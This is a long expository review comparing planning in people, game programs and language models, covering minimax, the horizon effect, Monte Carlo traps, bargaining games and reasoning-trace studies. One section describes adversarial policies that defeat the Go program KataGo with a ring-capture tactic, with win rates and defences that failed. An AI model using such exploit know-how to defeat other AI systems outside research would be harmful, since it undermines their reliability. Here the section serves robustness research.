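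The people who stopped planning at large losses in the pruning experiments had a better strategy available, since they regularly looked past small losses. Huys and colleagues varied the size of the large loss but did not scale all the payoffs together. If people prune to save effort, multiplying every payoff by five should make them look past the large loss more often. If pruning is a reflex, they should still stop there, and the larger loss might make them stop more often.

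## Errors beyond the search limit in game programs and in people

A bigger reward can make people look further ahead, but in most games neither people nor programs can look ahead to the end. Both have to stop somewhere and estimate how good the positions they have reached are. The resulting errors are easier to study in programs, because the programmer knows exactly where the search stopped and how the program scored the positions there.

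### Minimax and a cut that changes nothing

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon estimated that a full search from the opening position would cover about 10¹²⁰ continuations. He proposed searching to a fixed depth instead and scoring the positions reached with a heuristic function. In his example, a queen is worth 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, with small adjustments for features such as mobility.

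The program then works backwards, on the assumption that it will always choose the highest score and its opponent the lowest. This is minimax. It resembles Bellman's equation, with the opponent's most damaging reply in place of an average over chance outcomes:

V(s, d) = max V(s′, d − 1) on the program's turn, or min V(s′, d − 1) on the opponent's, with V(s, 0) = f(s)

Here d is the number of plies left to search, s′ is any position one move after s, and f is the heuristic value function. In Shannon's example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move.

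Alpha-beta pruning often reduces the work a program must do to choose a move. Suppose the program has found that White's first move is worth +1, and the first reply it examines to the second move scores −7. Black can hold the second move to −7 or lower, so the program skips the other two replies because they can't make that move better than the first. With 30 moves per position and a depth of six plies, pruning reduces the 729 million final positions to about 54,000 if the program always examines the best move first. With the worst ordering, it skips no positions. In either case, the chosen move is as good as the one a full search would find.

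People who stop considering a path at a large loss have no such guarantee. In the six-box task of the pruning experiments, the last move can gain up to 140 pence, so a path that is down 70 pence with one move left can still finish 70 ahead. Dropping that path is safe only if the planner has already found one worth at least 70.

The computer scientist John McCarthy thought that alpha-beta pruning "characterizes human play", according to *Alpha Beta*, a page on ChessProgramming.org. He may be partly right, since a chess player who finds a crushing reply to a move usually stops looking for other replies. But people also make unsafe cuts, dismissing moves that might prove good. Shannon warned that programs that examine only selected moves should not eliminate those that "merely look bad at first sight".

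### The horizon effect

Game programs that search to a fixed limit make a characteristic error, which the computer scientist and correspondence chess champion Hans Berliner named the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973). The program postpones a loss until it falls just beyond the search limit, then scores the position as if it had avoided the loss.

Suppose a program that searches three plies is about to lose a bishop, worth 3. It could advance a pawn to attack a knight. The opponent has to deal with the pawn first, which gives the bishop time to retreat, but only to a square where the opponent can still win it.

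| Ply | Accept the loss | Sacrifice the pawn first |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Program | Plays elsewhere (0) | Advances the pawn (0) |
| 2. Opponent | Takes the bishop (−3) | Takes the pawn (−1) |
| 3. Program | Plays elsewhere (−3) | Retreats the bishop (−1) |
| *Search stops* | **−3** | **−1** |
| 4. Opponent | | Wins the bishop (−4) |

The search returns −1 for the sacrifice and −3 for the alternative, so the program gives up the pawn. It then loses the bishop as well and ends at −4.

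Searching one ply deeper exposes this mistake. But two sacrifices in a row would delay the bishop's loss until ply 6, and a four-ply search would score that line at −2, which again looks better than −3. In his doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), Berliner reports seeing programs give away material like this for five or six consecutive moves, turning a position in which they were well ahead into a hopeless one.

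He also described a positive horizon effect, in which the program takes a benefit too early. In one of his positions, White can make two preparatory moves and then queen a pawn, and Black can't prevent it. A three-ply search doesn't reach that far, but it finds that pushing the pawn at once forces Black to give up a knight for it, so the program chooses the smaller gain. A person who withdraws savings shortly before a bonus is due makes a similar mistake, although impatience can cause the same behaviour even in someone who foresees the bonus.

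### What quiescence search leaves unfixed

Some of these errors come from scoring a position in the middle of an exchange. If White has just taken a queen and Black is about to take one back, counting the pieces gives White a 9-point lead that Black's next move will erase. Shannon saw that an evaluation function like his makes sense only in quiet, or quiescent, positions. A quiescence search therefore continues past the normal limit, usually looking only at captures, until none is worth making.

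This would correct the line in the table if the opponent could take the bishop immediately at ply 4. But in Berliner's own position, the bishop has retreated to a square where the opponent can't take it immediately but can trap it with a pawn move. That move is not a capture, so a quiescence search that follows only captures leaves it out and scores the bishop as safe.

Some programs of the time added a selective extension, searching two plies further whenever a new line looked best, to check that the advantage lasted. This detects threats that take one move to carry out but misses those that take longer. Berliner thought the lasting remedy was to apply the same rules in the main and quiescence searches, so that a program could not gain by shifting a problem from one to the other. His own program, CAPS-II, followed selected lines up to ten plies deep, while the best programs searched about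 five. It solved some deep combinations that they could not, but failed on some shallow problems that an exhaustive search would have solved. It also played poor chess overall because it considered only whether material was won or lost.

### When deeper search makes decisions worse

Around 1980 the computer scientist Dana Nau proved that the assumption behind all these remedies, that looking further is better, is false for a large class of game trees. In those trees, a program's choice of move gets closer to random as it searches deeper. Researchers call this search pathology.

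Searching deeper can increase errors because minimax selects extreme scores, and some scores are extreme because they are wrong. A small model illustrates this. Suppose every position offers two moves, wins and losses fall independently of one another, and the value function mislabels one position in ten. A position is lost for the player to move only if both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins. A program looking one ply ahead recognizes such a position only if both labels are right, which happens 0.9² = 81% of the time, so it errs in 19% of these cases. If exactly one of the moves wins, the error rate is 9%, and if both do, it is 1%. When 62% of positions are wins for the player to move (the share that stays constant from level to level), the overall error rate rises from 10% without search to 11.7% after one ply and 14.1% after two.

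Chess and most other familiar games break the model's assumptions. Neighbouring positions have similar values, since a player who is a queen ahead now will be ahead in nearly all the positions that follow. Value functions also tend to be more accurate late in a game, and some branches end in checkmate within the search, where the result is exact. Judea Pearl, who analysed the problem in the early 1980s, particularly emphasised these early endings.

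In 2010 Nau and colleagues reported that two chess endgames, a version of the seed-sowing game kalah and a sliding-tile puzzle all contain situations in which looking further ahead leads to worse decisions. In those situations a planner loses nothing by stopping early, whatever the reason for stopping.

### Traps that sampling misses

Minimax with alpha-beta did badly at Go, which has far more legal moves than chess and no simple way to score a position. Go programmers turned to Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible continuations and focuses more on moves that have done well so far. Because it samples selectively, it can miss a specific sequence of moves that leads to a loss.

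Raghuram Ramanujan, Ashish Sabharwal and Bart Selman (2010) studied what they called shallow traps, in which one bad move lets the opponent force a win within a few plies. In a trap five plies deep, for example, the opponent might have to find three moves in turn, each the only winning one out of 30. Random continuations would find all three once in 27,000 attempts, so the average result after the bad move looks almost normal. Monte Carlo tree search does better than random sampling because it returns to promising replies, but the first of the three moves may not look promising until the search has found the others. A five-ply minimax search finds the trap every time because it skips only moves that cannot change its result.

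Ramanujan and his co-authors found shallow traps throughout chess, even in games between grandmasters, and argued that such traps are unlikely in Go. They showed that a standard form of Monte Carlo search failed to identify these traps in chess, even though it spent much of its time on lines far deeper than necessary. The search failed because it didn't look deeply enough at the lines that contained the traps.

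### A circle of stones

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers first attacked it, combines Monte Carlo tree search with a neural network that proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. It learned by playing against itself. The number of visits, roughly the number of positions it adds to the tree before each move, measures how much it searches.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversary programs solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The first got KataGo to end the game too early and won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search at all, but a simple rule against early passing stopped it. The second, which was harder to stop, builds a group of stones that KataGo surrounds, then surrounds KataGo's ring and captures it. It beat the 2022 network in 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits, a search level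 at which KataGo is stronger than any human. Amateurs beat this adversary easily, because it plays poor Go apart from this one tactic.

People can learn the adversary's strategy too. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

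KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from ring-shaped positions. The original adversary then almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new network, and it recovered. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested a later KataGo network with more of this training, as well as two defences of their own. One put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. The other replaced its network with a vision transformer, which relates distant parts of the board more directly. Newly trained adversaries beat all three:

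| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 network | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022 network | 1 million | 82% |
| 2022 network | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 network, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 network, trained on ring positions | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| May 2024 network, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| Network after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
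| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rates at 1 million, 10 million and 100,000 visits come from only 40 or 50 games each. The defences did make attacks harder. One adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round network at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and the researchers had to train another for longer to get the 42% win rate.

KataGo's main fault is in its evaluation, although its failure to foresee a capture also looks like a horizon effect. Wang and colleagues found that more search helps, but the adversary still won most games when KataGo used 10 million visits, about 2,400 times as many as 4,096. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. When the capture was that close, KataGo was misjudging the current position, and the same wrong values steer its search away from the fatal line.

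KataGo's main developer, David Wu, reached a similar view in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the later study. He said that rings are rare in self-play, so the program gets too few examples to learn to judge them, and that rings vary so much that training on some kinds leaves errors in judging others. Another reader suspected a horizon problem, especially in a separate attack in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. Wu replied that this "gift" attack exploits a blind spot two or three moves deep in the network, not a horizon effect, which is why more search fixes it more easily. Tseng and colleagues also suspect self-play, since changing the type of network did not remove the weakness.

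These win rates don't describe the newest versions, because KataGo's website lists stronger networks released in March and April 2026. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026, but he began each game with a two-stone handicap in his favor. In the deciding game, this gave him an estimated 99% chance of winning before the first move. He could win by protecting that lead, so his victory doesn't show whether KataGo still has a blind spot.

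### Bargaining from the last round backwards

An amateur who has learned to watch for the ring avoids KataGo's blunder, but people also fail to look ahead in much smaller games. Eric Johnson, Colin Camerer and colleagues (2002) had pairs of people bargain over $5 for up to three rounds. The first player proposed a split. If the second player refused it, the sum shrank to $2.50 and the second player made the next proposal. If the first player refused that, the sum shrank to $1.25 and the first player proposed again. If the second player refused this last offer, both got nothing.

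Purely selfish players who reason backwards would agree in the first round. In the last round, the first player could keep nearly all of the $1.25, so in round two the second player would have to offer $1.25 of the $2.50 and would keep the other $1.25. In round one, then, the first player would need to offer only about $1.25 of the $5. People offered about $2.10 on average.

Generosity or fear of an angry refusal could explain this as well as a failure to look ahead. The researchers therefore hid the three sums in boxes on a screen, which opened only while the cursor was over them. Players spent most of their time on the first round's sum, and in roughly 10 to 20% of games they never opened one of the later boxes, so they could not have reasoned backwards from the sum inside it.

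When people bargained with a computer that they knew would play selfishly and rationally, they still offered about $1.80. After a short lesson in backward reasoning, their offers fell to about $1.25, and they looked more at the later rounds. Replacing the human opponent with a computer closed about a third of the gap, and the lesson closed the rest. The exact split may depend on the order of the treatments, but the lesson could hardly have changed offers so much if people had already known how to find the answer.

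Looking further ahead doesn't necessarily earn a player more in this game. People refused offers below about $1.80 around half the time. If they refuse half of all $1.25 offers, and a refusal leaves the proposer with at most $1.25, the proposer averages at most (3.75 + 1.25)/2 = $2.50. An accepted offer of $2.10 leaves the proposer with $2.90.

### The race to fifteen

In race games, the player who sees further ahead has an advantage, and fairness is not a factor because one player wins and the other loses. Uri Gneezy, Aldo Rustichini and Alexander Vostroknutov (2010) used a version in which two players take turns advancing a shared marker by one, two or three steps, and whoever reaches 15 wins.

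A player who lands on 11 has won, because the opponent can only reach 12, 13 or 14. By the same reasoning, whoever lands on 7 can reach 11 next, and whoever lands on 3 can reach 7. The first player should therefore start with three steps and can then always win.

Now suppose the first player knows about 11 but otherwise moves at random, while the second player knows all three targets. The first player has a one in three chance of landing on 3, and then a one in three chance of landing on 7. If the first player misses either target, the second player wins. The first player therefore wins only one game in nine, but could have won every game by knowing all three targets.

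People in the experiment played somewhat like this at first, making mistakes early in the race and playing correctly near the end. With experience, they worked out the targets backwards, from 11 to 7 to 3. Martin Dufwenberg, Ramya Sundaram and David Butler (2010) found a way to speed up this learning in a race to 21 with steps of one or two. People did better in this race if they had first played a race to 6, which is short enough to work out completely.

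Skill at searching one game does not guarantee success in another. When Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff (2011) had strong chess players race to 100, many reasoned backwards correctly, but not all did. Experience with such races supplies a rule, much like the one for Nim, that makes searching unnecessary. A player who notices that the targets in the race to 15 are four apart can extend the series to a race of any length.

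## Language models on planning tasks from psychology

Someone who has played enough short races can win a long one by following a rule, without searching. A language model may already have such a rule for almost any famous puzzle, because the text it learned from probably contains the solution, so a right answer may not show planning. A wrong answer is just as hard to interpret, because a model can fail in ways that no person would. Its errors are evidence of shared shortcuts only if people make the same errors under the same conditions.

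### Turning an experiment into text

Researchers run an experiment on a language model by describing in words what a participant would see, listing the permitted responses and having the model continue the text. If there are many rounds, they add each choice and its result to the text and prompt the model again. People usually see the task on a screen and get some practice, while a language model typically gets the written rules once and no practice.

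Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, showed how misleading the results can be. They gave GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, 12 well-known problems about judgement and reasoning. It solved six and made mistakes typical of people on the other six. But its training text probably included many of these problems, and small changes in wording showed that it differed from people. In a version of the card problem that Enke and colleagues used, GPT-3 chose the right cards when the list read A, K, 4, 7 and the wrong ones when it read 4, 7, A, K. It also still priced the ball at 10 cents when the question said that the bat cost a dollar more than the bat. A person who answers 10 cents to the original question has probably not checked the sum, but GPT-3 seems to have made the same error because it was completing a familiar text.

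De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) note in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* that researchers have no standard procedure for such experiments. Comparisons with people can also be hard to interpret when the models receive the task in a different format. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), 50 people played a graphical game and language models played a text version. With extended reasoning, the models matched or exceeded people at drawing inferences, but not at choosing what to sample. The models may be worse at gathering information, or the text version may make sampling harder.

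### The two-step task

Binz and Schulz also used new, computer-generated tasks, so that GPT-3 couldn't have memorized the answers. In one, the two-step task, GPT-3 chose planet X or Y, and a spaceship usually flew there but sometimes flew to the other planet. Over 200 runs of 20 rounds each, GPT-3 behaved like a planner, whereas people mix planning with habit. After a spaceship flew to the other planet, GPT-3 became less likely to repeat its choice of planet if it had found treasure and more likely if it had not.

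This pattern doesn't require much planning, however. The options had the planets' names, so GPT-3 could have produced the pattern by naming whichever planet last had treasure, or the other planet after a failure, without using the transition probabilities.

In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) gave the same task to 35 models from 2023 or earlier. Larger models were more model-based. GPT-4, the strongest model, was significantly more model-based than people, so it didn't reproduce the human mixture.

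More recently, *S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) tested several small models that pick an option directly and a Claude model that can reason first. Their average rewards ranged from 0.49 to 0.55, compared with 0.50 for random choice. Kool and colleagues had shown that planning earns almost no extra reward in the original task, so scores near chance can't show whether these models plan.

### Maps described in words

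In *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could use a cognitive map, a representation of how places or other things are connected. They adapted experiments in which people had moved through videos or sequences of images. Each prompt described connections between rooms, people or objects. These connections formed one of six graphs: a simple line graph, a tree, a deeper version of the line graph with chance transitions, and three "community" graphs made of dense clusters with few links between them.

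In the simplest case, a lobby leads to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads through room 3 to room 5, which holds $10, and room 2 leads through room 4 to room 6, which holds $50. The model should choose room 2. The researchers then changed something:

- **Reward:** room 5 now holds $100, so room 1 is better.
- **Connections:** room 3 now leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5, so room 1 is better again, although the chests have not changed.
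- **Shortcut:** a new door from the lobby opens a quicker way to the $50.
- **Detour:** the usual door to the $50 no longer opens, and the model has to find another way.

A model that had only memorized "room 2" would fail when the connections changed. GPT-4 did best overall. Its average score out of 1 was 0.99 when the goal was one step away, 0.82 at two steps and 0.55 at three. It scored 0.67 after the reward changed and 0.60 after the connections changed.

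Models did worst on the community graphs. Asked for the shortest path to a place one cluster away, GPT-4 failed all 30 times at the setting with the least randomness and succeeded at most 10% of the time at the others. Models invented connections, took several steps to reach a neighbouring place, or went in loops, even though they could correctly list the connected pairs of places. Instructions to search breadth-first helped GPT-4 find paths within a cluster, but rarely between clusters.

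Momennejad and colleagues did not set out to compare the models with people, and these errors don't look much like human shortcuts. A person who always heads for the bridge may take a detour, but the route exists and takes less search to find, whereas a route through an invented door can't be used. A better test of whether models share the human shortcut would be to check whether their detours pass through the bottlenecks, as people's should if they use bottlenecks as subgoals.

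Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, studied 11 newer open models with up to about 70 billion parameters. A typical prompt stated that Alice has a daughter Beth and Beth has a daughter Carol, then asked how Alice and Carol were related. Models with more than about ten billion parameters inferred these unstated relations, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names. The researchers swapped parts of a model's internal state between prompts and found that the model mostly stored each link separately and combined links when a question required it. This would explain how GPT-4 could list the pairs and still get routes wrong, though combining two links is much easier than finding a route between clusters.

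### Planning without writing the steps down

Many recent models produce text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested how far models can plan without one. They used star graphs, in which several branches of equal length lead out from a central node. The model gets a shuffled list of connections and a target at the end of one branch, and must name the first node on the path from the center to the target.

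For example, suppose the centre is node 7, the target is node 8, and the connections are 1–8, 7–2, 9–4, 5–1, 2–9 and 7–5. Working backwards, 8 connects to 1, 1 to 5, and 5 to 7, so the answer is 5. Nothing about the nodes next to the centre indicates this. The depth here is three, and longer branches increase it.

The researchers corrected accuracy for guessing. With k branches,

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

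so a model that is right 90% of the time with two branches has a skill of 0.8. They counted a depth as within a model's reach if it clearly beat guessing for at least one number of branches. Every model in this table failed at the next depth:

| Model | Preparation | Greatest depth reached |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, 1.6 million parameters | Trained only on this task | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Further training on the task | 3 |
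| Qwen 2.5-32B and Qwen 3-8B | Further training on the task | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o (August 2024) | Further training on the task | 5 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Instructions only | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026), reasoning off | Instructions only | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026), reasoning off | Three solved examples | 7 |

The examples showed GPT-5.4 only the answers, without intermediate steps, but they raised its average skill from 0.46 to 0.82 at depth five and from 0.19 to 0.63 at depth six. They also helped GPT-4o at depth three, raising its skill from 0.68 to 0.93, but the model remained near chance at depth five.

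The number of nodes doesn't explain the limit. GPT-4o failed on a 13-node graph with two branches of six nodes but solved 31-node graphs with ten branches of three. The main difficulty seems to be discovering the method. Models trained only on problems of depth six, seven or eight never beat guessing, while some trained on depth five could solve problems up to depth eight. Language models trained to write out the path backwards from the target solved problems of depth 20, the greatest tested, after about 20 rounds of adjustment. Xu and colleagues also cite Saparov and colleagues (2025), whose small networks planned at least 15 steps ahead without writing anything down, after training on a mixture of shallow and deep problems. The limit therefore depends on training and isn't fixed for this type of network.

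A depth of five to seven here measures something different from the four to six plies that van Opheusden and colleagues estimated for people playing four-in-a-row. A player faces new choices at every ply, while someone working backwards through a star graph follows a single chain, which would be easy on paper. Some of the models' errors suggest a search that ended too soon. On problems deeper than those in their training, the models often named a node partway along the correct branch, as if they had started at the target and stopped before reaching the centre. A person who lost track might do the same, but the researchers tested no people. The graphs also contain no gains or losses, so they can't show whether a model would stop searching when it reached a large loss.

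### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Thinking* that written reasoning has limits too. They tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles of adjustable size. The models solved small versions of the Tower of Hanoi, but their accuracy collapsed as the number of disks grew, to nearly zero at ten disks. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't prevent the collapse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but it failed a river-crossing puzzle much like missionaries and cannibals with three pairs of travellers, which takes 11 crossings.

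The best-known reply came from Alex Lawsen, who listed the model Claude Opus as his co-author. He later said that his reply had started as a joke and contained mistakes, but it raised three serious objections.

One was that the models reached the limit on how much text they could produce. A tower of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list them all. If a move takes about ten tokens (the short pieces of text that a model generates), ten disks need about 10,000 tokens and thirteen need about 82,000. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could produce only 64,000 in the test, so it could not have passed on the largest towers. The list for ten disks would fit unless the model had already used most of its tokens on reasoning.

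Longer lists of moves are also more likely to fail because of a small error, since one wrong move makes the whole solution wrong. A model that has a 99.9% chance of getting each move right would complete a seven-disk tower 88% of the time and a ten-disk tower only 36% of the time. Accuracy can therefore fall steeply as disks are added, even if the model is equally reliable at every move.

Lawsen also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. With a boat for three, six or more pairs can't get across, but the researchers had counted these cases as failures. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), and models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. The team also let models solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, which eased the output limit, but the models still failed at around eight disks.

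The remaining objection concerned tools. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, they produced correct ones. They could therefore state the method, but the program is a standard textbook exercise, so writing it is little evidence of how well they search. Later in 2025, Meyerson and colleagues described a system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that completed a 20-disk tower, which takes 1,048,575 moves. It asked a small language model for one move at a time and took a vote among repeated answers. The prompt supplied the rule for choosing moves, so the model had to apply a plan reliably but did not have to find one.

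Two of the original findings remain valid despite these objections. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on a solvable 11-move puzzle, a failure that neither the output limit nor the unsolvable cases can explain, and models of that generation made errors on medium-sized towers even when they were given the method. Both findings are about models from early 2025 working without tools, so they don't show that current models would fail.

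The results also don't show that the models fail as people do. Five disks strain people's memory, but the models handled them well. But on the river crossing, Shojaee and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically went wrong after about four or five moves, close to the sixth crossing, where people resist the necessary retreat. The model may simply have broken a rule at that point, though. To find out whether it was avoiding the retreat, researchers would have to record which moves it tried at each crossing, as they did with people.

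### Human-like choices and human training data

Hou's version of the clicking task shows that a model can score well without behaving like a person. People had a reason to limit their clicks, but Hou let the models reveal payoffs without penalty. Qwen3.5-4B, a small general-purpose model, revealed 15.5 locations per round on average and earned 17.40 points, almost as much as the 17.55 from revealing everything. But when Hou had it predict the clicks people had made, it gave them less than half the probability that random guessing would. Four other models stopped without revealing anything in all 23,750 episodes. "Stop" was always the first option on the list, so they may just have favoured whatever came first rather than being extremely thrifty.

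One way to make a model behave more like people is to train it on their choices. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) describes Centaur, which was made by further training Llama 3.1, a general language model with 70 billion parameters, on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than existing psychological models in almost every experiment. When it played the two-step task by itself, its behaviour ranged from habit to planning across runs, as it does across people.

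Centaur may be useful for predicting behaviour, but it can't show whether machines would develop human shortcuts independently. If it avoided large losses in the six-box task, the obvious explanation would be that it had learned to do so from people who avoid them. It uses about the same amount of computation to predict the choice of someone who planned five moves as of someone who stopped after one, so copying a human shortcut doesn't save computation.

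The imitation is also incomplete. Minitaur, a smaller model trained on the same collection of experiments, was one of the four models that never clicked in Hou's test. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared people with Centaur and general-purpose models such as GPT-5, and reports that models and people selected goals differently.

Ordinary language models present a milder form of the same problem, because they learn from human writing and often from human ratings of their answers. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback were about 12% closer to people on ten measures of behaviour than models without that training. A language model that takes a human shortcut may therefore have learned it from people. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so any errors it shares with people can't have come from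 human games.

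## How reasoning models spend their deliberation compared with people

A reasoning trace gives researchers more to compare with people than a model's choices alone, because it also includes moves the model considered and rejected. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses traces from games of four-in-a-row to find out how far ahead language models look and whether this affects the moves they play.

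### From a trace to a search tree

Twenty-seven models played a tournament on the same 4-by-9 board that van Opheusden and colleagues used with people, with each pair playing four games. For 13 of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, the developers release only summaries of the reasoning traces, so Chen and colleagues analysed the other 14, which produced 9,696 traces. Nearly all of these 14 are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

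GPT-5 converted each trace into a tree containing only the moves named in the trace. For example, if a model considers a central square with two possible replies and a corner with none, its tree has a breadth of two candidate moves and a maximum depth of two plies. As a check, a person transcribed 140 traces by hand. GPT-5's trees had the same maximum depth as the person's for 98.6% of these traces and were identical for 75%. Most of the mismatches were small.

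The reasoning models' average maximum search depth was 1.78 plies, ranging from 1.00 to 3.48 across models. Van Opheusden and colleagues had estimated people's depth at 4 to 6 plies. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the methods differ: they read the reasoning models' search trees from text, while the human trees come from a model fitted to people's moves. The human estimate also depends on when that fitted model stops searching. The reasoning models probably look less far ahead than people, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

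Models with larger trees won more games. GPT-OSS-120B, which played at two effort settings, built larger trees and won more often at the higher one. Breadth predicted winning, but depth didn't improve the prediction once the researchers had accounted for breadth. This is weak evidence that depth doesn't help, because there were only 14 models and depth and breadth tended to rise together.

### Deep lines and the final move

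A model might write out a long line of play and then ignore it. To test this, Chen and colleagues compared four rules for turning a tree into a choice. All four score positions with a pattern count h, much like the one in the human model, and make higher-scoring moves more likely. They differ in how much of the tree they use. The most general rule is

V(s) = (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · (best value among the next positions in the tree)

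where "best" means best for whoever is about to move, and a position with nothing after it is worth h(s). The weight γ runs from 0, which ignores everything after the candidate move, to 1, which counts only the ends of the lines.

Suppose move A leads to a position that scores 2.3, but the trace includes a reply that lowers the score to 0.3. Move B scores 1.8, and the trace includes no reply to it.

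| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Preferred move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tree (γ = 1) | 0.3 | 1.8 | B |
| Discount (here γ = 0.1) | 2.1 | 1.8 | A |
| Myopic (γ = 0) | 2.3 | 1.8 | A |
| No tree | 2.3 | 1.8 | A, unless a legal move missing from the trace scores higher |

The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough data. When only one of the two rules was right, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The fitted γ was close to zero for every model. Van Opheusden and colleagues had found the reverse in people, whose moves they could not predict well without a search tree. The models' trees still carried some information, because every rule that used them did better than the rule that didn't. The moves a model considered helped to predict its choice, but what it wrote about the later consequences did not.

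The result still held, though less clearly, when the researchers replaced the human-derived patterns with more general ones. For three of the 13 entries, γ was then between 0.21 and 0.44, so deeper positions may have had some influence. Because the pattern count includes the opponent's threats, the myopic rule can reject an immediately losing move without examining the opponent's reply. The extraction method may also put the full-tree rule at a disadvantage. If a trace lists three squares that the opponent needs to complete a line, the tree records them as three alternative replies, even though the model was not simulating those replies.

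The deletion test avoids most of these problems. Chen and colleagues removed passages from the traces of three models, gave each edited trace back to its model, and had the model name a move with almost no room for further thought. They always removed the passages announcing the final decision. Removing only those passages changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. The table shows how often the move changed when they removed other passages as well. Each cell lists the three models in the same order.

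| Further edit | Branch of the chosen move | Largest rejected branch |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Restore passages that mention only the candidate move | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| Also restore passages about the replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

Removing the chosen branch from the trace often changed the move, so the trace does matter. But restoring the passages about the candidate alone was nearly enough to bring back the original choice, and restoring deeper passages reduced how often the move changed by at most 2.1 percentage points.

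This is good evidence that the models don't reread their deep lines when they choose a move, but weaker evidence that those lines had no effect. A passage that mentions only the candidate move may include a verdict, such as a remark that the move looks strong, which the model reached after working through the replies. To rule this out, researchers would have to delete the deep passages before the model writes its verdict and let it continue from there.

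Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons why models might neglect their own lookahead. The models may be poor at passing values back up a search tree scattered over a long text, or they may have learned to react to obvious threats instead. The neglect could also be sensible. If a model has a 15% chance of misplacing a piece at each imagined ply, the board it imagines four plies ahead is right only about half the time (0.85⁴ ≈ 0.52), so it may do better to rely on the nearer position.

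The study covers only one game. The models with readable traces all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may use lookahead differently.

### Tokens and response times

People also think longer about some problems than others, and several studies have asked whether models vary their effort in the same way. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) compares people's response times with the number of tokens in models' reasoning traces. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes seven kinds of problem, of which arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models, and puzzles about coloured grids took the most.

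For DeepSeek-R1, Hu and Wang (2026) report in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* an average correlation of 0.57 within each kind of problem and a correlation of 0.97 across kinds. The within-kind figure accounts for about a third of the variation between problems. The correlation across kinds is striking, but it is based on only seven averages.

*Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues, 2026) objects that the match may be superficial. Changing the length of GPT-OSS-120B's traces hardly affected its accuracy on five of six tasks. The model also wrote about as much when adding single-digit numbers as when adding double-digit ones, which people find harder. The researchers suggest that models learned from examples in which harder problems came with longer solutions, and that the models reproduce this pattern without needing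 the extra text.

Hu and Wang tested two GPT-OSS models at three effort settings and reached a more favourable conclusion. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more for the harder kind of arithmetic problem. Carrying a digit reliably slowed people down when problems used numerals but not when they used words, and the larger model's token counts showed the same difference. A general habit of writing more for harder-looking questions would be unlikely to produce that pattern. But the effort setting barely changed how much the models wrote for arithmetic, so Hu and Wang think the setting acts as an upper limit, while training determines how much a model writes for each problem. In four-in-a-row, the setting changed how much GPT-OSS-120B searched and how often it won. Extra tokens may therefore help on harder problems even if they make little difference on problems that are easy for a model.

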